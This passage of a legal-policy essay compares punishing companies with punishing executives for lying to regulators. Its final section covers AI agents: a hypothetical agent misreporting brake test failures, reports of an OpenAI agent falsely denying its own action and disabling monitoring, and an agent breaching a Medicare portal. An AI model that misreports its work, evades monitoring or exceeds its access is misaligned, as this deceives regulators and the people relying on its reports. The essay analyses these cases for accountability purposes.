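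Events after 2021 are less encouraging for those who favor penalizing the corporation. Boeing paid a penalty, promised reforms and, according to prosecutors, broke that promise. Supporters can answer that a fine equal to the company's gain, with no monitor, was a poor test of their approach. But prosecutors had the chance to be much tougher the second time, and they still settled without a conviction or a monitor.

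Holding senior managers to a duty, as Britain does, would have avoided the argument about Forkner's knowledge. Two teams at Boeing gave two FAA groups different descriptions of the same software. Under a rule like Britain's, the regulator could have asked which executive was responsible for keeping those descriptions consistent, and whether that executive had taken reasonable steps to do so. One reasonable step would have been to send every change in the flight controls to both FAA groups. That may not have looked necessary in 2016, when the two groups were not sharing the information with each other either.

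The 2025 agreement moves slightly in this direction. When it ends, Boeing's chief executive and chief compliance officer must certify that the company has met its compliance obligations. They could be prosecuted for a false certificate, but, as under Sarbanes-Oxley, only if they knew it was false.

### The evidence that would decide between them

Boeing's internal records from March 2016 to July 2017 would settle much of this. They could show who approved the change to MCAS, whether anyone asked how it affected training, and who knew that the technical pilots were working from an old document. An email telling a senior manager that the training group had not heard about the change would suggest that prosecutors should have pursued more senior people. If the records show only that engineers assumed someone else had told the group, the case for punishing the company is stronger. If managers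 ignored repeated warnings about poor communication with the FAA but did not know of any particular lie, that would be the best argument for a duty.

A record of Loffing's phone call would help show whether Forkner was wrongly accused or merely the easiest person to charge. The prosecutors' reasons for not charging his deputy or anyone more senior would also help.

New criminal charges against individuals are unlikely, because the usual five-year limit has passed for conduct before the crashes. Civil lawsuits are now the most likely source of new evidence. In August 2026, subsidiaries of the airline Norwegian, which are also suing Boeing, asked a judge to order the questioning of a former Boeing executive. They believe he knows what Boeing's top leaders were told during the aircraft's development, according to Law360's *Norwegian Air Affiliates Seek Boeing Exec Depo In 737 Case*.

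## Does either kind of penalty reduce misconduct? What has been measured

Researchers have followed hundreds of companies after their settlements, and thousands of managers after the authorities named them as offenders. Their findings can help show whether Boeing's record after its 2021 agreement is typical. Most of this work measures what happens to people and companies after they are caught, and much less of it measures whether the threat of punishment deters others. The closest thing to a natural experiment is a South Korean law about workplace deaths.

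All research on whether penalties reduce misconduct is limited because nobody can count the offences that the authorities never discover. Suppose companies tell regulators 100 serious lies a year and the authorities discover 20 of them. A new policy then cuts the number of lies to 80 but raises the chance of discovery to 30 percent. The authorities now discover 24 lies, so the policy appears to have failed, although it prevented a fifth of the offences. Conversely, if prosecutors lose staff, the number of known offences can fall while the real number rises. For accounting fraud, the economists Dyck, Morse and Zingales estimated the undiscovered share by studying the collapse of the auditing firm Arthur Andersen in 2002. Its clients had to hire new auditors, who had good reason to examine the books closely. Based on what emerged, the economists estimated that only about a third of such frauds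 are normally discovered. A similar estimate for lies to safety or environmental regulators would need a comparable event that exposed many companies to new scrutiny.

### Companies after fines rose and prosecutions fell

The US government publishes yearly estimates of robberies and assaults but makes no attempt to estimate corporate crime. Lund and Sarin (2021), in *Corporate Crime and Punishment*, therefore looked for substitutes and chose three:

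- Banks and other financial firms must report suspicious transactions of $5,000 or more to the government. Reports that named the firm's own insiders as suspects rose between 2012 and 2019 at every agency that received them.
- Customers can complain about financial companies to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. From late 2014 to August 2019, complaints rose for every type of product except mortgages.
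- Anyone who suspects a breach of securities law can send a tip to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The number of tips rose in nearly every year from 2011 to 2018.

Over roughly the same period, prosecutors charged fewer companies and few senior executives, while the fines they imposed mostly grew. Lund and Sarin conclude that corporate crime probably increased and that relying on fines is partly to blame.

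Lund and Sarin's data show that reports increased, but this is weak evidence about deterrence. Every company faced the same change in enforcement, so there is no unaffected group for comparison. People may also have become more willing to report. The SEC pays successful informants 10 to 30 percent of what it recovers in larger cases, and in 2015 it began penalizing companies whose contracts discouraged tips. Lund and Sarin accept that greater willingness to report explains some of the rise, but argue that if people had simply been learning how to complain, mortgage complaints would have risen too.

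But in two of their own examples, complaints rose sharply when alleged misconduct that had gone on for years became news. Credit card complaints about Wells Fargo nearly doubled in late 2016, around the time of its scandal over fake accounts, and student loan complaints jumped in early 2017, when the bureau sued the lender Navient. Complaints may therefore follow publicity about misconduct more closely than misconduct itself.

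Lund and Sarin also examined 384 prosecutions of listed companies from 2001 to 2018 and found a steep rise in repeat offending. Repeat offenders paid fines about twice as large as other companies did, but these companies were so much bigger that the fines were tiny relative to their size. HSBC paid $1.9 billion in a 2012 deal with prosecutors after admitting that it had helped drug cartels launder money. It made a second deal, over currency fraud, the year after the first expired, and a third, over tax evasion, in 2019, before the second had ended.

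This fits the view that very large companies treat fines as a business expense, but size alone could also explain it, because a bank with hundreds of thousands of employees has more chances to offend than a small manufacturer with equally good controls. The count of repeat offenders also begins in 2001, and a company cannot be a repeat offender until its second case, so the number would have grown even if nobody's behaviour had changed. Given these problems, Lund and Sarin mainly recommend that the government start measuring corporate crime.

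### Agreements, guilty pleas and monitors

If all companies face the same change in policy, researchers can instead compare companies that prosecutors treated differently. Shirley's *Crime and Punishment* (2023) does this for American listed companies that settled criminal cases between 2003 and 2018. Some pleaded guilty, and the others received a deferred prosecution or non-prosecution agreement, which Shirley groups together. The paper compares how each group's record changed after settlement.

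Companies with agreements became less likely to face another prosecution or an SEC case over their accounts, while companies that pleaded guilty showed no similar improvement. But companies with agreements were more likely than those that pleaded guilty to break federal, state and local regulations afterwards. Among companies prosecuted for financial crimes, both groups had to correct their published accounts more often than before, and those that pleaded guilty were more likely to have serious weaknesses in their internal controls.

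These results are hard to interpret because prosecutors do not choose between the two outcomes at random. A company that has already dismissed the offenders and improved its procedures is more likely to get an agreement, and it would probably have offended less anyway. Prosecutors who discover a new offence during an agreement can also extend the agreement instead of filing a second case, so the company does not count as a repeat offender. The rise in regulatory violations is harder to explain in these ways, because the agencies that record them mostly had no part in the settlement. That result is also more relevant to the deception of regulators.

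Shirley cites a 2023 study by Gallo and colleagues, which found that companies with an independent monitor committed fewer regulatory violations during their probation, but that violations rose once it ended. Outside supervision seems to restrain a company only while it lasts. If so, the Justice Department's recent preference for shorter agreements and fewer monitors makes these agreements less effective.

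The best American evidence that enforcement deters at all comes from another study that Shirley cites, by Trung Nguyen (2021). After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the FBI moved agents from white-collar crime to counterterrorism, and it moved more of them in some parts of the country than in others. White-collar crime increased significantly where enforcement weakened. Because the attacks had nothing to do with fraud, this is much more convincing evidence than a national trend. However, the study concerns the likelihood of being investigated, and investigators pursue both companies and individuals, so it does not help to choose between penalizing one or the other.

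### What happens to the managers

Preet Bharara, then the chief federal prosecutor in Manhattan, complained that companies predict disaster if they are prosecuted, but that after they settle "the CEO even gets a raise". Garrett, Li and Rajgopal tested this in *Do Heads Roll?* (2018) by comparing 109 large listed companies that settled federal criminal cases with about 2,800 others.

In the year they settled, 23.4 percent of the prosecuted companies replaced their chief executive, compared with about 12 percent in a normal year. After adjusting for company characteristics and general trends, Garrett and colleagues estimated the increase at 10.7 percentage points, and most of the departures were forced. Average total pay fell from $10.8 million to $9.6 million in the two years before the settlement, then rose to $10.2 million. Chief executives who kept their jobs received unusually large bonuses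 in the year of the settlement.

Iwasaki's estimate of what chief executives risk left out dismissal, and these figures help to fill the gap. If a crime has a 33 percent chance of detection, and every detected crime leads to a settlement, it adds

0.33 × 0.107 ≈ 3.5 percent

to the chief executive's risk of losing his job. If he values the job at three years' pay, or about $30 million, his expected loss is a little over $1 million. That is more than the $700,600 that Iwasaki calculated for his shares and options, and far more than the expected fine. A case against the company can therefore threaten its leader seriously, though a generous severance package would soften the loss.

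The 109 cases cannot show that prosecution caused the dismissals. The 2008 financial crisis, for example, may have led to both prosecutions and leadership changes. The cases also include chief executives who had nothing to do with the crime, and it is not a failure of justice if they kept their jobs.

Managers whom the authorities name as offenders fare much worse. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008) followed all 2,206 people whom the SEC and the Justice Department held responsible in 788 cases of false financial reporting from 1978 to 2006. By the end of the proceedings, 93 percent had lost their jobs. Prosecutors brought criminal charges against 28 percent, and those jailed received sentences averaging 4.3 years. Many also lost money on their shares, paid fines or could no longer serve as company directors. Of the large studies, this one is the most relevant to deceiving regulators, because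 the false accounts went to the SEC as well as to investors.

The results differ from those for Garrett's chief executives mostly because the studies followed different people. Karpoff and colleagues tracked people the government had identified as responsible, while Garrett and colleagues tracked whoever ran the company. A manager's career is likely to end if the authorities name him, but a settlement with the company alone usually leaves its chief executive in place. Establishing who did what can therefore lead to heavy penalties for those responsible, even without prison.

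Most offenders never reach that stage, because companies keep the matter to themselves. *Who Pays for White-Collar Crime?* (Healy and Serafeim, 2016) used a survey by the accounting firm PwC of 667 companies around the world that had discovered a crime by someone connected with them during the previous year. Only 17 percent had reported it to a regulator.

| | Dismissed the offender | Took legal action |
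|---|---|---|
| All 667 companies | 78% | 40% |
| Companies that reported the crime | 87% | 56% |
| Companies that did not | 76% | 37% |

The companies punished senior executives less severely than junior staff, except when the senior executive was a woman. They were also more lenient when a crime could be seen as benefiting the company than when the offender had stolen from it. This supports Coffee's suspicion that a company regards an employee convicted of a profitable offence as a casualty rather than a wrongdoer. Someone who lies to a regulator to get a product approved is the kind of offender a company has least reason to punish. However, the figures come from a survey of the companies themselves, and those that had covered up a crime were unlikely to report it.

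In a preliminary draft, *Which Corporate Victims Get Justice?*, Admati and Buchak (2022) searched newspapers for serious harms caused by American companies and checked whether legal action followed. It did in 55 percent of all cases and in 90 percent of those where the victims were shareholders. Individuals very rarely went to prison for any kind of harm, but they were more than twice as likely to do so when the victims were shareholders as when the victims were customers, workers or others. Prosecutors were also more likely to bring criminal charges when the government was the victim.

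A company that lies to a regulator deceives the government, but the people it injures are often passengers or patients, so it is unclear which pattern applies. Newspapers also miss offences that attract little attention, so the true share without legal consequences is probably higher than 45 percent. Other figures from Admati and Buchak suggest that penalties are usually light. In a public database of more than 512,000 corporate violations that led to penalties of at least $5,000, only 1,897 were criminal cases, fewer than four in a thousand. They also cite an estimate that 37.5 percent of civil violations of the Clean Air Act remained profitable even for offenders who were caught and penalized.

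### Asking managers what would stop them

Researchers can avoid the problem of hidden offences by asking people what they would do. In an experiment published in 1996, the criminologists Raymond Paternoster and Sally Simpson gave business students and executives short invented stories about a manager who could fix prices, pay a bribe, falsify sales figures or break emissions rules. They varied the details at random and asked participants how likely they would be to do the same, and how likely and how severe they thought punishment would be.

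Threats of punishment reduced participants' willingness to offend, but mainly among those who had no strong moral objection to the act. Those who thought it seriously wrong said they would refuse, almost regardless of the risks and rewards. Random variation makes this study an experiment, which is rare in research on corporate crime. But participants had no bonus to lose and no superior pressing them to meet a target, and people may overestimate their own honesty, especially when a researcher is asking.

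In 2007 the Office of Fair Trading, then Britain's competition authority, published a survey by the consultants Deloitte that asked about 200 companies what deterred them from breaking competition law. They ranked criminal penalties for individuals first and the disqualification of directors second, followed by bad publicity, which ranked ahead of fines on the company and lawsuits for damages. This ranking directly supports individual liability, but no British court had yet imprisoned anyone for taking part in a cartel, so the companies were judging an untested threat. Companies also have an interest in telling a regulator that larger fines would achieve little.

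*What Works?*, a 2016 systematic review by Natalie Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, pooled the existing research and found that punishment alone did not reliably deter corporate crime. Combinations of measures, such as inspections together with penalties and advice, reduced it most consistently. Regular inspections with some cooperation or education also looked promising. The pooled studies covered very different offences, most were not experiments, and few could separate the effect of punishing a manager from that of punishing the company. The findings therefore do not prove that punishment fails, but they are evidence against the view that tougher sentences will work without better detection.

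### South Korea makes chief executives answer for deaths

South Korea's *Serious Accidents Punishment Act* (2021) applies when someone dies at work, or when several people are seriously injured or fall ill. The person responsible is whoever represents and runs the business, or whoever has equivalent authority over safety. In a large company this is often the chief executive. He must set up a safety system with enough staff and money, prevent accidents from happening again, carry out official orders and ensure the company obeys safety law. He commits a crime if he fails in these duties and an accident results, even if he was away from the site and did not intend any harm.

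| | After a death | After serious injuries or illness |
|---|---|---|
| Executive | At least 1 year in prison, a fine of up to 1 billion won (roughly $700,000), or both | Up to 7 years in prison or a fine of up to 100 million won |
| Company | Fine of up to 5 billion won | Fine of up to 1 billion won |

The company is not fined if it supervised its managers properly. The act also lets victims claim up to five times their losses when the breach was intentional or grossly negligent.

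The law resembles the duty that American courts impose on food and drug executives, except that it lists what the executive has to do. It is especially useful to researchers because it was phased in, so for two years some executives faced prison for neglecting safety while others in the same country did not. It took effect on 27 January 2022 for employers with at least 50 staff and for construction projects worth at least 5 billion won. On 27 January 2024 it was extended to smaller employers, with some 830,000 workplaces, according to Asia Business Daily's *8.3 Million Jobs at 830,000 Small Businesses at Risk*. Employers with fewer than five staff remain exempt from the rules on workplace accidents.

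Researchers can use this with a method called *difference-in-differences*, which compares the change among covered employers with the change among the rest. Suppose deaths per 100,000 workers fall from 4.0 to 3.5 at covered employers and from 6.0 to 5.7 at smaller ones. The estimated effect of the law is

(3.5 − 4.0) − (5.7 − 6.0) = −0.2.

Subtracting the second change removes whatever affected both groups, such as better equipment. This matters in South Korea because fatal accidents were already becoming much rarer. *Challengeable Legislation Against Fatal Occupational Accidents in Republic of Korea* (Kang, 2022) reports 15.56 deaths per 100,000 workers in 2000 and 4.31 in 2021, the last year before the act took effect. In a simple comparison of deaths before and after the act, a decline that began two decades earlier would have looked like an effect of the law.

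Park, Woo and Lee, in the American Journal of Industrial Medicine, applied the method to national accident statistics for 2017 to 2023. They found no statistically significant fall in injuries or deaths as a result of the act, but occupational disease declined significantly in construction. They looked at three outcomes and several industries, so one positive result could be chance. Many occupational diseases also take longer than two years to develop.

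### How much the Korean result shows

The study could easily have missed a real effect. Fatal accidents are rare, so chance affects the yearly total. If 200 people a year die at covered employers, luck alone will often move that number by 14 or more, enough to hide an improvement of 5 or 10 percent. Employers also had a year's warning before the first phase and three years' before the second. Large companies may have improved safety in 2021, when the study still counted them as untreated, and small ones may have begun preparing in 2023. Finally, executives could not be sure how courts would use the new act for the first 15 of the 24 months, because no court sent a chief executive to prison under it until April 2023, when the head of a steel company received one year.

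Small employers may also be a poor guide to what would have happened at large ones. According to Kim (2024), in *Fewer workers die at industrial sites*, a labour ministry official said that workplaces with fewer than 50 employees, which the act did not yet cover, had driven a fall in deaths in 2023. The ministry also pointed to a slump in construction, where new projects had dropped by 24.4 percent. If the slump reduced work at small building sites more than at large ones, deaths at small employers fell for reasons unrelated to safety, and the comparison would make the law look less effective than it was. Researchers could reduce this problem by comparing employers just above the 50-employee threshold with those just below it, though some companies may have stopped hiring at 49.

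Changes over a short period can be misleading. Deaths at the ten biggest construction companies fell from 27 in 2022 to 10 in 2023, then rose to 21 in 2024, the news site Bizhankook reported. In the first quarter of 2026, accidents killed 113 workers nationwide, 24 fewer than a year earlier, but deaths in manufacturing rose by 79 percent, according to Kim (2026), in *While total workplace deaths hit record low, manufacturing sector fatalities soar 79%*. Since 2024 the law has covered all but the smallest employers, so it has become much harder to tell how much of these changes is due to the law.

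Companies reacted to the act, but perhaps not always by making work safer. The share that carried out risk assessments rose from 33.8 percent in 2019 to 71.8 percent in 2023, but some of this increase may be the defensive paperwork that critics of strict duties predict. Weeks after the act took effect, Asia Business Daily's *Busy Preparing 'Bulletproof Documents' for the Boss* described companies looking for ways to avoid responsibility if an accident happened. The courts may have encouraged this. In Bizhankook's count of guilty verdicts, the most common failings were the lack of a procedure for finding hazards (cited 24 times) and of standards for evaluating safety managers (22 times). An executive who reads those verdicts learns that he needs the procedures, but it is much harder for a court to judge whether anyone on site follows them.

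*Can the Serious Accidents Punishment Act Reduce Serious Accidents?* (Park and Hahn, 2024) presents a theoretical model in which greater liability for executives does not guarantee fewer accidents, because the result also depends on how much control executives have over workers. A study by Kyunghyun Kim and Sungmin Seo, which Asia Business Daily reported in January 2026, found that the act may have the side effect of discouraging long-term investment, including investment in environmental and social goals. That finding does not show whether accidents fell.

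Even a clear result would not settle whether individual or entity liability works better, because the act raised penalties for executives and companies at the same time. The result also would not carry over directly to deception. Researchers can count deaths at work far better than lies, because deaths are difficult to conceal. The threat of prison might work better against lying than against accidents, since people choose to lie, while accidents usually result from neglect and bad luck. But it might also work less well against lying, because an executive can check for missing guard rails more easily than for lies.

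### Comparing the two kinds of liability directly

A fair comparison needs companies that differ only in who faces punishment, and some existing laws come fairly close to providing that. Britain's corporate manslaughter law punishes only the company and only for deaths, according to Asia Business Daily's *South Korea's Punishment of Companies for Industrial Accidents Among the Highest*. But Britain and South Korea differ in too many other ways for a comparison of their death rates to mean much. Changes within one country are more useful. Ha studies an earlier Korean reform that extended companies' liability for accidents to contract workers. In September 2025 the South Korean government announced a plan to fine companies with three or more deaths in a year up to 5 percent of their operating profit, with a minimum of 3 billion won, according to *Tougher punishments for industrial accidents,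 but prevention still lacking* (2025). If such fines took effect while executives' penalties stayed the same, researchers could compare their effect with that of the 2022 law.

For deception, a regulator would do better to run an experiment. Suppose it supervises 8,000 companies that file safety or emissions results, and divides them by lottery into four groups of 2,000:

| | Company's fine unchanged | Company's fine tripled |
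|---|---|---|
| No personal duty | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| Named executive must take reasonable steps to ensure honest filings, or face a fine or ban | Group 3 | Group 4 |

The regulator would then pick one filing from each company at random and repeat the tests itself. This would detect false filings directly, including those that no informant or crash had exposed. Some would be honest mistakes, but the lottery should spread these evenly across the groups, so a difference between groups would still show the effect of the penalties. The regulator would have to check every group equally often and assign each the same number of investigators. Otherwise, it would be testing the effect of the chance of being caught instead of the effect of who is punished.

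If 5 percent of filings are false under the existing rules and a penalty reduces this to 3 percent, the regulator would need to check about 1,500 filings in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement, so the 2,000 in each group would be enough. If both penalties work, telling them apart is much harder. The regulator would need nearly 20,000 filings per group to distinguish a rate of 3 percent from one of 3.5 percent. Most regulators supervise far fewer companies than that, so they would have to combine several years of results.

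Some companies would object that it is unfair to decide by lottery who faces a heavier penalty, but South Korea's phased start was open to much the same objection. A regulator could promise to extend the new rules to everyone after three years and use the lottery only to decide who goes first. It could hardly assign the threat of prison by lottery, so the experiment would test fines and bans, and the deterrent effect of prison would remain uncertain.

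The fourth group would show whether the two penalties work better together than alone, which none of the existing studies can show. Suppose the personal duty alone and the larger company fine alone each reduce false filings from 5 to 4 percent. If the two together reduce them to 3 percent, each has its full effect even when the other is in place, and a government has good reason to use both. If the rate stays near 4 percent, one can largely replace the other, and the government can choose whichever is cheaper to enforce and does less harm to people who did nothing wrong.

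## Who answers in law when an AI system deceives a regulator

Prosecutors who cannot prove what an executive knew can often still find a lower-level employee who lied. That may change as companies use AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, to write reports, because an agent could produce a false statement without any employee having lied.

### A false report that nobody knew was false

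A hypothetical company makes brakes for freight trains and must report its test results to a federal safety regulator. It gives an AI agent the records of 1,000 tests and asks for a safety report. The records list 40 failures, but the agent reports 4. A compliance manager reads the report, believes it and files it, and the regulator lets the company keep selling the brakes.

In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had falsely denied one of its own actions to a user, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

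The brake report meets most of the conditions for an offence under § 1001. The number is false, it could influence the regulator's decision, and the regulator is a federal agency. But the manager committed no crime, because she did not know the number was false. Prosecutors would normally charge whoever had deceived her, but here that was the AI agent, which they cannot charge. § 1001 applies to "whoever" makes a false statement, and federal law defines that word to include people and companies but not software.

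The company also escapes liability, because *respondeat superior* makes it liable for the crimes of its employees and agents, and so far none of them has committed one. Lawyers use "agent" for a person who acts on someone else's behalf, and the American Law Institute's restatement of agency law, which courts often follow, treats a computer program as a tool of whoever uses it. The collective knowledge doctrine doesn't help prosecutors, because no employee had looked at the 40 failures.

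Neither the manager nor the company is guilty of making a false statement. The regulator can still withdraw its approval, and many safety laws let it impose a civil penalty without proving that anyone knew the statement was false.

### Facts that would make someone guilty

Suppose the manager had read an email from a test engineer saying that about 40 brakes had failed. She would then have known that the report was false, and the company would be guilty through her. A vaguer warning would be weaker evidence that she knew. If engineers had told her that the agent got figures wrong in three earlier reports, filing the fourth unchecked would have been careless, perhaps even reckless, but she may still have believed it was accurate.

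She could also be guilty through wilful blindness, but only if she strongly suspected that the agent had changed the figures and acted to avoid finding out, for example by asking the engineers to stop sending her the raw results. Merely failing to open the test records would not be enough.

Suppose a director had told the agent to produce a report with fewer than ten failures, whatever it took. If he expected it to make up the number, he is guilty, because he used the agent as a tool and the manager as an innocent messenger. If he meant for the engineers to fix the brake and retest it, he is not guilty. Prosecutors may not be able to tell from the instruction alone which he meant, so they would look at his experience with the agent. If the same instruction had produced false figures in March and he repeated it in June, a jury could reasonably infer that he wanted false figures.

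If a director gives such a target to an AI agent instead of a middle manager, no subordinate can testify against him in return for a lighter sentence. Prosecutors would have to rely on records of the agent's instructions and actions, if the company kept them.

Someone may also discover the error after the report is filed. If the manager has seen the test records by the time the regulator asks about the brake in May, and she still repeats that only 4 failed, she commits a new offence, even though software wrote the original report.

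### What people at OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The dispute about OpenAI's notice to the government is conventional, because it concerns what people at the company knew and when they said it, rather than what the agent did.

Many of the dates come from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident internally by 12 August. OpenAI told the government 29 days later, on 10 September, by emailing an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, did not notice the email until the following afternoon.

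OpenAI later said it had wanted to finish its investigation and give the agencies a detailed account. Richard Marles, who was acting prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier in September and said that Altman did not mention the incident (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email*, 2026). Altman may not have known about it, so this does not show that he was hiding anything. At a parliamentary hearing, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised and said the company had learned to inform others "even with partial information" (Pearlman, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026).

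OpenAI wrote in the email that its review had found no evidence that the model accessed "patient-level records, personal information or credentials". In a public statement 19 days later, on 29 September, it said that the model had retrieved credentials. OpenAI may have learned more in the meantime, or it may have used "credentials" in two different senses. Australian law makes it an offence to knowingly give a government agency misleading information, so the legal question would be whether anyone responsible for the email already knew about the credentials. No public evidence shows that anyone did.

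OpenAI also used AI to help write the email, according to a Guardian report cited in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). There is no sign that this caused the discrepancy, but it means a company has already sent a government a safety notice partly written by AI, so the brake example is plausible.

Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said in September that an inquiry would examine whether OpenAI could be criminally charged, according to Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026). By November, the Guardian was reporting that the company would not face criminal penalties.

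### The responsibility gap

In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias described the general form of the problem in the brake example. People normally hold a machine's maker or user responsible because one of them can predict and control what it does. But a machine that learns can change its own behaviour after it leaves the maker, so nobody can fully predict it. Matthias concluded that blaming the maker or user would then be unjust, and that society must either give up such machines or accept a *responsibility gap*, where harm occurs but no person meets the usual conditions of blame.

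One reply is that people choose to use the machine. The brake company may not have been able to predict that the agent would write 4 instead of 40, but it knew that such systems sometimes produce false statements, and it could have checked one number against the test records before filing. On this view, the company is to blame for not checking, even though nobody is to blame for lying. This reply works well when checking is easy, but less well when the agent did an analysis that no employee could repeat in the time available.

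An AI system can be treated differently from a broken gauge, even though a gauge could produce the same false number without anyone wanting to prosecute. An agent told to deliver a good result may err repeatedly in the company's favour, whereas a gauge is as likely to err against the company as for it. Repeated errors in its favour give the company a financial reason not to look too closely. If the law punishes only knowing lies, companies have an incentive to let software write their most awkward reports.

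### Treating the software as part of the company's mind

The law professor Mihailis Diamantis would close the gap by changing what counts as a company's knowledge. *The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020) applies to companies an argument by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers that when a man with a failing memory relies on a notebook, the notebook is in effect part of his memory. Diamantis argues that a company can likewise think partly with its algorithms, so courts should sometimes treat it as knowing what is stored on its servers and intending what its automated systems decide.

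Applied to the brake report, this could make the company guilty even though no employee had noticed the discrepancy. The test records on the company's server showed 40 failures, and its agent had processed them, but the report gave the number as 4.

But § 1001 also requires the false statement to be wilful, and a wrong number may only be a mistake. A court would have to decide whether the agent's behaviour was close enough to an intention to deceive. It might compare the agent's intermediate notes with the final report, or run the agent again with a different target to see whether the number of reported failures changed, but neither test has an agreed threshold for finding intent.

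The proposal could also discourage good record-keeping, for the same reason that strict fines can discourage companies from monitoring their staff. If everything on a server counts as the company's knowledge, the company may prefer to keep less there.

Most companies will also rent their agents from an AI developer, which raises the question of whether the law should treat an agent's state of mind as the company's or the developer's. In *Algorithms Acting Badly* (2021), Diamantis suggests attributing an algorithm's actions to a company that controls it and seeks to benefit from it. The brake company fits this test better than the developer because it chose the task, could have rejected the report and profited from the approval. The developer might still share the blame if it sold the agent for this kind of work knowing that it falsified test results.

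Existing law offers partial precedents. In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), a dispute about trades made by computer programs, Singapore's highest court looked at what the programmer had known. That worked because he had written fixed rules, but nobody writes a rule that produces a particular sentence from a modern AI agent. Australia's federal criminal code comes closer to what Diamantis wants, because it lets a court find that a company had the required intent or knowledge if its culture encouraged or tolerated the offence. The manager's filing would be the act, and a habit of accepting convenient figures from the agent could establish the guilty mind. Under such a rule, the court judges how people ran the company and doesn't have to decide what the software intended.

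### Making the company pay without a guilty mind

Legislators can make the company pay for any materially false report, whether a person or an AI system wrote it, so that no one has to prove that anybody knew it was false. Arlen and Kraakman's argument for strict liability easily extends to AI systems, since the company decides how much to check and should bear the cost of checking too little.

A Canadian tribunal has already decided a similar question in civil law. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had misinformed a customer about discounts for bereaved travellers. The tribunal took the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and rejected the idea. It ordered Air Canada to compensate the customer because the company had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The customer did not have to show that an employee knew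 the information was wrong.

Deloitte also paid without a finding about anyone's state of mind. The consulting firm had written a report on welfare compliance for an Australian government department, and an academic, Chris Rudge, discovered that it cited works that did not exist. The report also attributed a quotation to a court judgment that did not contain it. According to Particle News' *Deloitte to repay final installment after errors in A$440,000 welfare report*, the firm agreed to return the last payment on its contract, and a corrected version disclosed that it had used an AI model for parts of the work. Because the department was a client and not a regulator, it could ask for a partial refund.

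Strict liability has the same drawbacks for deception by an AI system as for offences by people. It also carries less blame than a conviction for lying, though that may be appropriate when no person lied.

### The person who signs

Another solution is to require a named officer to certify that he has checked the report. The law could then punish him for not checking, regardless of the agent's state of mind. American courts already apply a similar rule to lawyers.

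A lawyer who signs a federal court filing certifies that its claims are sound to the best of his knowledge, "formed after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". Since 2023, judges have repeatedly applied this rule to lawyers who cited court decisions that an AI system had invented.

The first well-known case was *Mata v. Avianca* (2023). Steven Schwartz, a New York lawyer, used ChatGPT for legal research, and his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the resulting filing without reading the decisions it cited. The judge fined the two men and their firm $5,000 in total. He wrote that there was nothing improper about using a reliable AI tool, but that lawyers must make sure their filings are accurate. He penalised them largely because they stood by the invented decisions after the other side and the court had questioned them.

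*Wadsworth v. Walmart* (2025) is closer to the brake example. One lawyer drafted a document that cited nine decisions, eight of which did not exist, and two others, who had not read it, let him add their signatures. The judge fined the author $3,000 and the other two $1,000 each for signing, although neither of them had used the AI tool or known about the false citations.

In *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), the knowledge was divided between two firms. A lawyer at one used AI to prepare an outline, and lawyers at the other put it into a brief without checking it or knowing where it came from. About nine of the brief's 27 citations were wrong. The retired judge overseeing the dispute ordered the firms to pay about $31,000 and chose not to penalise any individual. Courts can therefore use the same signing rule against the person, the firm or both.

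These cases show that a duty to check can work without proof of lying, but it would be harder to enforce in a safety case. Anyone can look up a court decision in a few minutes, and opposing lawyers have good reason to, whereas a regulator may never repeat a brake test. The penalties have not ended the problem. A public database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin had recorded hundreds of such cases by late 2025, though nobody knows how many more there would have been without the fines.

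A signing duty can also put the blame on the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish warned that when an automated system fails, people tend to blame the nearest human, even one who had little control over it. Just as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside, she argued, the person who takes the blame protects the system and the organisation behind it.

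In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company, which had switched off the car's factory-fitted automatic braking. They charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation. The case fits Elish's point only partly, because investigators concluded that Vasquez had been looking at a phone and could have prevented the crash. But people who monitor a machine that nearly always works will sometimes stop watching, and Uber knew that when it designed the job.

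If the brake company gives its compliance manager a 300-page report, one afternoon to read it and no access to the test records, her signature does not make the report more accurate and only provides someone to blame. The duty should fall on an officer who can have the figures independently recalculated and delay the filing until that is done. He should also have a defence if he ordered sensible checks and they missed the error. Without these conditions, a company could protect its directors by hiring people to sign.

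### What the AI laws say about false statements

As of December 2026, the best-known AI laws in Europe and the United States penalise companies for false statements but have no separate penalty for the employees or directors who make them.

| Law | False statements covered | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general rule | Incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to an authority's request | €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |
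| EU AI Act, developers of general-purpose models | The same, in reply to a request from the European Commission | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | Materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or the developer's own safety framework | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | False or misleading statements about safety | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
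| Illinois's SB 315, from 1 January 2027 | The same as in California | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The European fines apply to whoever provides or uses the AI system. That can be a person who runs a business alone, but being a company's director does not in itself make someone liable. The Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model for negligence as well as intent, so it would not have to prove that anyone knew the information was false. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine would be €300 million. Both EU rules in the table cover only replies to requests, so a misleading report that a company sends on its own initiative would have to fall under another part of the Act.

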